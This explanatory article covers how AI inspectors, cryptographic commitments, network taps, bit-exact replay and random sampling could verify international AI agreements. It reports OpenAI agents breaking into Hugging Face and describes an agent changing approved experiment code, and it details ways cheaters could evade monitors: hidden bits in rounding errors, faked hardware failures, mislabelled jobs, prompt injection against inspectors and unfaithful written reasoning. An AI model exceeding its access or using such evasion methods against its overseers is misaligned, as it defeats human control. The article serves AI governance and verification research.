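# Using AI systems to verify AI agreements and make AI development more transparent

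## Why AI is proposed as an inspector of AI development

AI verification means checking whether a company or state that develops AI is keeping to a rule or promise about how it does so. For example, two rival states might agree to limit automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run the experiments used to build better AI systems. Each might promise that a human researcher will approve every such experiment in its laboratories. Checking these promises would require the laboratories' code, experiment records and AI agent logs. But neither state would let the other read them, because the same files contain the methods that keep its laboratories competitive. Each would have to take the other's word, and each would have a reason to cheat before the other did.

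To get around this, some researchers propose that an AI system read the files instead of a foreign official, and that only its answer leave the building. An AI inspector is an AI system that reads evidence about AI development and reports whether the developer appears to have kept a stated rule. The inspected party ("prover" in technical papers) is the company or state under examination. The verifying party ("verifier") is the state, regulator or evaluator that wants the answer. In the example, each state has both roles.

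Verification means checking a claim against evidence. Transparency is broader and looser, and means that a developer makes its activities visible whether or not any rule applies to them. For example, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed the measure as a way to pace the industry. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Publishing these figures is transparency, and it would become verification if a rule limited perplexity and someone outside OpenAI could check the figures against the training records.

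*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes two purposes of verification besides catching violations. It deters parties that expect to be caught, and it lets a party that is keeping the rules show that it is. An honest inspected party therefore wants good verification too, since others have little reason to believe its assurances without it.

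### Proof and secrecy pull against each other

Evidence good enough to prove compliance usually reveals other sensitive information too. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. A state that opens its data centres may show a rival where its industrial or military systems are weak. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a company risks exposing the insights its lead depends on.

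A case from November 2026 shows that this happens even between parties on good terms. Four researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was moving, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

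McCandlish's second reason is serious, because evidence about dangerous research can also show others how to do it. But readers of the redacted report cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety reasons and which it removed for business reasons.

The verifying party also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model knows how to build a biological weapon may contain that knowledge, and a developer that sees the test in advance can train a model to pass it while defeating its purpose. Harack therefore argues for mutual privacy, in which neither side sees the other's material but both can trust the result.

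### What a visitor to a data centre can see

Arms inspectors have often been able to rely on sight, for example to count missile launchers. AI chips, however, look much the same to a human inspector whether they are running a forbidden experiment or answering a customer's questions. The inspector can count the chips and use cameras to confirm that nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin such physical inspections immediately, given access. But to learn what the chips are computing, the inspector would have to read the code and data, which the host refuses to allow.

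Limits on quantities are easier to check, because the verifying party can add up chip use without knowing what the work was about. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agreement bans training runs above two million chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If its owner declares jobs totaling 7 million, and the verifying party confirms that the jobs were as described, only 200,000 chip-hours remain, too few for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. It is still hard in practice. Checking the declared jobs may require rerunning some of them on machines that both sides trust, which would have to be built. A cheater can also spread one run over many small sites, or find a more efficient method that needs fewer chip-hours.

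Compliance with the agreement on automated research can't be checked with such a sum. Its rule depends on what code, data or text means, so somebody has to read the material and judge it. An AI agent that rewrites part of a training program may be doing routine maintenance or testing an idea for a stronger model, and both jobs can use the same chips for the same number of hours. Likewise, a log entry can record that a human approved an experiment without showing whether that person understood it.

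Testing the finished product does not remove the need for evidence from inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

### Ways to prove something without showing it

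Cryptographers and arms controllers have worked on related problems for decades, and most proposals for AI inspectors borrow from them.

A **commitment** is a cryptographic fingerprint of a record. The inspected party mixes random digits into a file, runs the result through a public formula and hands over the short string this produces, but keeps the file. The string reveals nothing about the file's contents. If the party later produces a version with even one comma changed, the formula gives a different string, which exposes the change. A commitment therefore prevents the party from secretly changing the record later, but it cannot show that the record was accurate in the first place.

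A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a textbook example, a person wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, one red and one green. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend has strong evidence that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Similarly, an inspected party can prove that a particular program, run on data it has committed to, gave a particular result, without showing the data.

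A **trusted execution environment** is a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can attest to which program it is running. Two parties can agree on a program, load it, feed it secret data and see only the output. Harack notes that Nvidia's recent AI chips already support the technique, usually called confidential computing, and thinks it is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets. He would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China, because its designers did not build it to resist great powers.

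An **information barrier** is an arrangement that examines secret evidence and releases only an agreed, very short answer. The idea comes from nuclear warhead inspection. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for a way to confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium. A radiation detector could do this, but its full readings would also have revealed details of the weapon's design. So engineers added electronics that compared the readings with agreed thresholds and lit a green or red lamp, which was all the inspectors saw. An AI inspector that reads a laboratory's secret files and answers only "compliant" or "not compliant" would work the same way.

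### What AI adds

All of these methods require someone to state exactly, in advance, what counts as a pass. That is possible for conditions such as plutonium above a certain mass or a training run below a certain size, but nobody has written a formula for "this experiment was meant to produce a more capable AI system". A language model can read an experiment's code, the notes around it and the messages of the agent that proposed it, then judge its purpose much as a human expert would. This is the strongest reason for using AI. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complex properties without leaking the material, though they added that this would need favourable developments in AI technology.

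Another reason is the volume of material to inspect. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as saying there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". AI systems are therefore already reading developers' records on behalf of outsiders, because there is too much for people to get through. The investigators said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The volume of material shows that human inspectors need assistance,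 but not that an AI assistant's conclusions are sound.

The last reason is that an AI inspector's memory can be erased, whereas a human inspector will remember what they saw in a rival's source code. Harack writes that both sides can examine a program down to the byte and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires, but no one can guarantee this of a person. Two states could similarly run an AI inspector on a sealed machine with no outside connection, release one agreed answer, and then wipe the machine.

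Harack's argument is about programs in general, and only part of it applies to an AI inspector. The software around the model, which controls what goes in and what comes out, is ordinary code that both states can read. The model itself consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can confirm by reading them that its judgments will be sound. The states might therefore become confident that the inspector cannot leak information but remain quite unsure whether its judgments are right.

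### The inspector comes from the industry under inspection

A handful of companies make the models that are best at reading code and logs, and those same companies most need inspecting. If an American model examines Chinese laboratories, China has to worry that the model's makers trained it to report false violations or to leak secrets through the wording of its answers. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese model. If a company offers its own model to check its own records, the company is in a good position to know what the model tends to miss, and the model may share the blind spots of the systems it examines.

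Arms controllers faced a similar problem with warhead detectors. The host country feared that the device would leak secrets, and the visiting inspectors feared that the host had rigged it to show a green light whatever was in the container. Their solution was to keep the electronics simple enough for both sides to take apart, which isn't possible with a large language model. Harack and colleagues ask who watches the watchers, and they hope that having several competent parties check one another may be enough.

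Even if people cannot inspect the inspector, they can measure how it performs on records where they already know the truth. Its detection rate is the share of real violations it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of compliant records it flags. If 10 of 1,000 experiment records break the rule and an inspector flags 8 of them, its detection rate is 80 percent. If it also flags 50 of the 990 compliant records, its false alarm rate is only about 5 percent, but 50 of its 58 accusations are wrong. Between rival states, each false accusation could become a diplomatic incident, so a single accuracy figure is of little use in judging whether an inspector is fit for the job.

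### How feasible verification is

The proposal that AI developers make claims outsiders can check predates the proposal that AI do the checking. In April 2020, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and many co-authors from universities, institutes and other companies published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that published ethical principles could not by themselves earn a developer trust. Their ten proposed remedies included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, records of how a system was built, and secure hardware, but did not include having an AI system read the evidence.

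Brundage also co-wrote the Oxford Martin report, which contains the fullest general assessment so far. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst case, in which developers can split training across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover that work too. They rated examples from five families of agreement under these assumptions.

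| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
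| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreement on automated research belongs in the fifth row. The report sketches a scheme for getting from "no" to "yes". Special-purpose hardware in each data centre would produce commitments to everything the machines process. The inspected party would later bring the true data to a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, where agreed programs would test it against the rules.

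These ratings are expert judgments based on a literature review and conversations across several disciplines. Nobody has built the full scheme. The ratings mainly concern whether the right data can reach a trustworthy machine. Harack and colleagues leave states to decide whether an automated check would then satisfy them or whether human judgment is also needed, a choice that matters a great deal for semantic rules.

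Sceptics are closer to this position than they may sound. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today, which matches the "no" in the Oxford table. Harris differs mainly on the politics. He thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects the two presidents to make a deal directly, but only after a disaster. On that view, the verification tools would have to be ready before anyone had agreed to use them.

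### The demand at the end of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They believe the world lacks these tools.

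Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access like that of an employee, but each company decides what they can see. Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the pledges in September. In October Anthropic brought in six METR employees but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI said in a statement to the US broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't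 be enough* (2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have accepted internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards under a White House accord from the end of September. The accord covers "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. Officials and the companies set dates for these measures on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire its own external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by that January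 date to review its compliance.

There is less to check between governments. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange testing practices, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for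 AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than both accounts by reporting agreed guardrails, but it is a weak source for so large a claim.

None of these accounts mentions inspections, declarations or any other means of checking. The Shenzhen understanding would also be among the hardest to verify, because whether a human was really involved in a military decision depends on what counts as involvement, and the systems are secret. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding agreement between states that both limits AI development and provides for verification. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

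## Turning a rule into a checkable question and securing the records

To be useful, an AI inspector needs a question with a definite answer and records that the inspected party could not have altered or hand-picked. Treaties and company promises rarely contain such questions. If the aim is to "limit automated AI research," for example, two honest people could read the same laboratory's files and disagree about whether it had complied.

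*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) restates rules as measurable properties of AI models, the data that goes into and comes out of them, and the code that trains them. For example, a promise to stop developing a dangerous model becomes a ban on any new model that descends from it and performs better. The verifying party then checks every rule in much the same way, by establishing which models, data and code the inspected party used and testing them. A restated rule can still fail to serve its purpose. For example, a model trained with less computing power than a treaty allows may still be dangerous. The paper treats choosing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

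The amount of judgement involved varies a great deal from rule to rule.

| Rule | Evidence needed | What ordinary software can settle | What needs an AI inspector's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computing | Chip inventory, logs of chip activity, training code, copies of the model saved during training | The total computing used, and whether a rerun matches the logs | Little, mainly whether several smaller jobs amount to one run |
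| Only approved models in use | Fingerprints of the approved models, records of what the chips ran | Nearly everything, since a model's fingerprint is either on the list or not | Whether a new model deserves approval |
| No use of AI for listed purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns | Users' requests, the model's answers, the conversation around them | Known phrases and known offenders | Whether a request serves a forbidden purpose |
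| Models must reason in text that people can read | Model design, training code, samples of reasoning | Whether the model passes its reasoning along as text or as raw numbers | Whether the text makes sense and fits what the model then did |
| A human must approve every AI experiment that an AI system designs | Experiment code, job records, AI agent logs, approvals | Whether a signed approval came before the job | Whether the job was AI research, who designed it, and whether anyone really reviewed it |

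For the computing cap, compute accounting does most of the work. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report also lists logs of chip activity and outside measurements, such as power draw. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development.)

The rules on approved models, forbidden uses and readable reasoning follow examples in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI. He argues that totals, such as the amount of computing used in training, are not enough to check compliance with such rules. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the model, chips and software are all as they should be and only the meaning of the request breaks the rule.

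Cankaya wants models to produce readable reasoning that they need to do their tasks and that accurately reflects their goals and actions. An inspector can test the first condition by blocking the written reasoning and seeing whether the model still succeeds. The second is harder to check because the inspector can only compare the text with what the model did, and a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer.

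### A limit on autonomous research as a tree of questions

The rule that a human must approve every AI-designed experiment breaks down into five questions about each computing job:

1. Was the job an experiment meant to help build a better AI system? If not, the rule does not apply.
2. Did an AI agent design the experiment? If not, the rule does not apply.
3. Did a human researcher sign an approval before the job started? If not, the job broke the rule.
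4. Did the job run the code that the researcher approved? If the code changed afterwards, did the change alter the experiment? If it did, the job broke the rule.
5. Do the records show that the researcher examined the experiment before signing? If not, the case goes to human investigators.

Suppose an agent submits a job labeled "maintenance". The code trains two versions of a small model and compares their scores, and in its notes the agent proposes using the better version in the laboratory's next large model. An AI inspector can conclude that the job was AI research and that the agent designed it, despite the label. Ordinary software then finds a valid approval, signed three minutes before the job began, but the fingerprint of the approved code doesn't match that of the code that ran. The difference is harmless if the agent only corrected a misspelled file name, but if it added a third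 version of the model, nobody approved the experiment that ran.

The inspector must also be allowed to answer "cannot tell", since otherwise it has to guess. The parties must then agree on what happens after that answer, because if it has no consequences, a laboratory can avoid being found in violation by keeping poor records.

Negotiators could make the rule easier to check by requiring the researcher to write a sentence predicting the experiment's result, which would leave some evidence of whether the researcher understood the experiment. An AI agent could draft that sentence too, so the inspector would have to check where the wording came from. Negotiators could also require the software that assigns jobs to chips to refuse any research job without a signed approval.

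Small experiments are also hard to verify. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, because approximate measurements may not distinguish small violations from noise. A useful experiment may need only a few chips for an afternoon. *Article IX* of a draft treaty that would restrict some AI research outright instead provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work and live, and auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. This is far more intrusive for individuals, but it could catch research that does not appear in computing records.

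### Why the records come first

Suppose a laboratory ran 1,000 AI-designed experiments and ten of them had no approval. It could hide this by handing over only the records of the other 990, writing the ten approvals afterwards, editing the agents' logs, or running the ten experiments on unmonitored chips. In each case, even a perfect AI inspector would correctly report that the records it was given contain no violation.

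Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that must all be true: the inspected party did the work it declared, that work followed the rule, the party did no undeclared work in its known data centres, and it has no hidden data centres. An AI inspector that reads records for meaning addresses only the second claim. A sensible cheater will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the chance of catching the cheater is roughly the chance of detecting a violation of that claim. If the inspector would catch 99 percent of violations in the records but the verifying party has only a 10 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, the whole arrangement has about a 10 percent chance of catching a cheater.

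Commitments help with part of this. If the laboratory must hand over a fingerprint of each approval when the researcher signs it, an approval written a week later will have the wrong date. But a commitment cannot show that a record was true when it was made, so the verifying party also needs fingerprints of what the machines actually sent and received, and a way to test the laboratory's account of how the machines produced it.

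### The 2026 reference design

Cankaya's working paper describes how to collect both. It assumes two rival states with the best hackers in the world, each working with all of its domestic companies. His method is meant to fit onto existing AI hardware. He calls the paper a draft and invites experts to find its mistakes.

Take a single request that a laboratory's AI agent sends to a model, asking for a plan for the next experiment. The system would handle it as follows:

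1. Network taps, devices that read the data passing along a cable, sit on the links in and out of each group of AI servers. They compute fingerprints of all the traffic in slices. They do not interpret it, so the agent's request is just part of a stream of bytes.
2. Only the fingerprints leave the building. These are the commitments, and both parties store them. The outgoing cable passes through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light down two paths. The inspected party receives one copy, recomputes the fingerprints and confirms that nothing else went out.
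3. The inspected party keeps the full data and writes a manifest, which lists the files that the fingerprints belong to.
4. Days or months later, the verifying party picks some of the commitments at random and challenges the inspected party to open them.
5. The inspected party feeds the matching data into an isolated group of machines at the same site. If data is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the party has failed the challenge.
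6. The machines replay the computation to check that the declared model, given this request, produces this answer.
7. An AI inspector reads the request and the answer and judges whether they broke a rule.
8. Separate machines, one set trusted by each party and one by a third party, compare their results. Nothing leaves unless the results are identical. By default the output is only the list of commitments checked, and if there is a problem it points to the suspicious ones.

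The machines are separate because neither state can trust the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that such a change is nearly impossible to find. Cankaya's solution resembles the one for warhead detectors. Each party relies on its own machines, and the parts both must trust, such as the glass splitters, are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

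Replay needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to guarantee that they aren't rigged. Cankaya would have an untrusted chip do the calculation without seeing the answer that the inspected party claimed. A small, simple computer would hold the claimed answer and compare it with the chip's result. A rigged chip would then have to do the calculation because it couldn't copy the claimed answer.

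Comparing machines protects against tampering but does little to improve the judgement. The results must be identical before anything leaves, so in practice all the machines have to run the same AI inspector on the same material. If that inspector misreads an experiment, every machine will make the same mistake.

Checking the rule on autonomous research also requires evidence from outside the AI servers. A researcher may approve an experiment through the company's office software, whose messages never cross a tapped cable. The system could establish the time and content of an approval only if the approval passed through a tap before the job started.

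### Replaying a computation exactly

Running the same model twice on the same request can give slightly different numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip does billions of additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

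If an auditor tolerates small differences, a cheater can hide messages in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that the best approximate checks still leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 million bits a second. A cheater who controlled all the output could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

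*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor can often avoid the problem. If the inspected party records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and the number of requests in each batch, the auditor can reproduce the original result down to the last bit. Cankaya did this with software that imitates several kinds of Nvidia chip, so the auditor does not need the same hardware. The auditor can also use the rounding errors to identify which hardware and software produced an answer. The method fails if the order of some additions in the inspected party's software varies between runs, so an agreement would have to forbid that.

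A verifier can also replay only part of a calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt its secret model to their data. The company saves the intermediate numbers at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer commitments to them. The customer later chooses a block and a training step, and a trusted execution environment recalculates that portion. This takes little computation, but it accepts small rounding differences and depends on hardware that rival states would have reason to distrust. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, and the verifier checks the calculation by asking the company to reveal selected values.

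As a fallback, Cankaya proposes replacing the isolated machines with zero-knowledge proofs, so that no device controlled by the verifying party touches secret data. He cites zkLLM, a system that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a mid-sized language model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, about 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Such a proof shows only that a calculation was done correctly. To check a rule that depends on meaning, the inspected party would also have to run the AI inspector and prove the inspector's calculation, which could be much longer.

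### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system, though some of its parts are in everyday use. Stock exchanges, armies and telephone companies use devices that tap and record network traffic, and Deutsche Börse used 60 of them at its Frankfurt exchange. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and addressing of network traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which does not yet exist.

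The tap that two hostile parties can share exists as a design and a simulation. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues processed 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as many. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but say real tests are still necessary.

Replay has been tested on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with software that Cankaya has not yet tried to speed up. The isolated machines that check one another are only a proposal, although warhead inspectors have built simpler equipment on the same principle. AI inspectors exist as early prototypes, and Cankaya lists their resistance to prompt injection (text planted in the records to change what the inspector does) as an unsolved problem.

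The design also suits running a model better than training one. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests on its own, and the taps can copy the text going in and out. Training may link every chip in a data centre, so the taps would have to surround the whole centre or copy the much faster traffic inside it.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also wants it to be ready within weeks or months of a decision. That timeline looks optimistic given how much remains untested.

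### How many records to check

The verifying party cannot replay and read everything, but it does not have to. Let f be the share of records that contain a violation, and let s be the inspector's detection rate. The chance that a randomly chosen record contains a violation and the inspector flags it is f × s. The chance that this does not happen is 1 − f·s, and the chance that it fails to happen in n separate draws is (1 − f·s)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

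**1 − (1 − f·s)^n**

Suppose one record in 1,000 breaks the rule, so f is 0.1 percent. A perfect inspector that reads 3,000 samples has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. If the inspector detects only half of the violations it reads, the chance falls to 78 percent, and the verifying party needs about 6,000 samples to bring it back to 95 percent. A mediocre inspector can thus compensate by reading more samples, though it will also raise more false alarms.

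The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so checking can still take little work as AI grows. But in a large data centre, even a small share of requests can be a large number. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day, 0.1 percent of which is 17 million. If a cheater needed only 10,000 forbidden requests a day, a sample of 3,000 would have less than a 0.2 percent chance of including one.

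The verifying party can improve its odds of finding a violation by sampling from a smaller pool. If a laboratory runs 20,000 AI experiments in a month and 20 lack approval, the violating share is again 0.1 percent, and 3,000 samples are enough. Sampling only experiments relies on the labels in the manifest. A cheater would label forbidden experiments as customer traffic, so the verifying party also has to sample the other categories to check the labels.

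The formula holds only if the sampling is random, the inspected party commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifying party will choose, and the inspected party cannot avoid handing over a chosen record by claiming to have lost the data.

Another assumption is that the inspector's errors are independent, so that missing one violation does not make it more likely to miss the next. This is doubtful when the inspected party is trying to deceive it. Suppose a cheater finds a disguise that has a 50 percent chance of working, but works every time if it works at all. With 3,000 samples, the chance of catching a violation is then about 48 percent instead of 78 percent. More samples can't raise it above 50 percent, so to do better the verifying party needs a different inspector.

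The formula also assumes that all work is recorded, which may be the hardest condition to meet for research. The taps proposed by Cankaya and colleagues make it hard to get the results of a secret calculation out of the cluster, but they do not prevent the calculation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could still send about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips by choosing when to fake a hardware failure. They reason that almost any useful result is far larger than that, but the result of an experiment may be just that one training method beat another, which takes a single bit. A thousand such results a day would be valuable to a laboratory secretly automating its research, so a limit on research needs a separate check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.

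### Deterring a cheater who must stay hidden

Perfect security against a hostile state is probably impossible, but Cankaya argues that verification does not require it. He borrows the idea of a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such a party holds back when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. If a secret research programme is worth 5 to a state and the state would lose 10 if exposed, any chance of detection above 50 percent is enough to deter it. Even the inspector that misses half of the violations would deter the state, because with 3,000 samples it has a 78 percent chance of catching a violation.

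A cheater is also more likely to be caught the longer it operates, because a single failure can expose a covert programme, whereas an open attacker can fail repeatedly and try again. If each day's audit had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the programme, it would have about a 4 percent chance of surviving a month. The verifying party can also recheck old records with better software, which may detect a disguise that earlier inspections missed. The cheater cannot change those records in the meantime because it has already committed to them. Rechecking partly addresses the problem of correlated errors, provided that the inspected party has to keep the data for long enough.

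The argument has weak points, some of which Cankaya acknowledges. A state can build a copy of the verification system and practise against it in secret until an attack works reliably. It may also be able to blame a software fault for any mismatch, which would make being caught less damaging. A government that expected a few months of secret automated research to give it a permanent lead might accept a high risk of exposure, because by the time it was caught the other side could do little about it. Deterrence would then depend on catching the programme early enough for a response to matter.

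### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues suggest that states combine several kinds of evidence. Each of their six layers of verification could in principle support all four claims, including that declarations are accurate and that there are no hidden data centres.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips are doing | Attackers may break them, and repairs may mean replacing the chips |
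| Network taps | Work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signals | Work with existing chips | Imprecise, so small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, with many precedents | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with many precedents | Depend on how well people can lie |
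| National intelligence | May work without the other side's cooperation | More hostile, and hard for third parties to check |

Chip features would give the best evidence if states could trust them, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand a determined state. A fault built into the hardware usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Nvidia shipped roughly four million chips to data centres in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because states can add them to existing machines and replace them separately. Baker and colleagues still expect all three technical layers to be open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems. States could start using the layers that rely on people much sooner.

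Combining the layers makes a violation more likely to be exposed. If three of them each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5 percent. The layers also make one another harder to defeat. For example, a state that wants to defeat a network tap needs engineers to design the attack and technicians to install it, and any of them might reveal it.

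That protection weakens as AI takes over the work. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have had many possible informants. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people in a position to inform. The problem is worst for a limit on autonomous research, because a laboratory breaks that limit by handing work to AI agents, which leaves fewer people who could report it.

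## Telling training from other computing by hardware signals

Sampling and replay test the work that an inspected party declares, but the party could run an undeclared job on the same chips. Inspectors could notice such a job by monitoring the chips' power draw, memory use and temperature, which follow patterns that depend on the work the chips are doing. A workload classifier is a program that infers from these patterns whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else.

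Telling training a model from running it (inference) matters because many rules apply only to training. From October 2023 to January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the fullest test of whether a classifier can distinguish training from inference. (ML is machine learning, and telemetry means readings a machine reports about itself.) Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier and then spent five rounds trying to fool it.

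### What the classifier sees

Owners of Nvidia chips can read the chips' built-in measurements with a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the amounts of data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chip. A more detailed monitoring method they cite makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

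To run a model, a chip passes text forward through the model's layers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each of the model's numbers to reduce its error. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari regard the extra energy this uses as the one trace of training that a cheater can't remove, because the model would not learn without the backward pass.

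Energy use alone does not identify training. The classifier cannot detect how much text a chip is processing, and a chip serving customers may use as much energy as one used for training if it processes three times as much text. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simpler test based on how many calculations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of 286 setups that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

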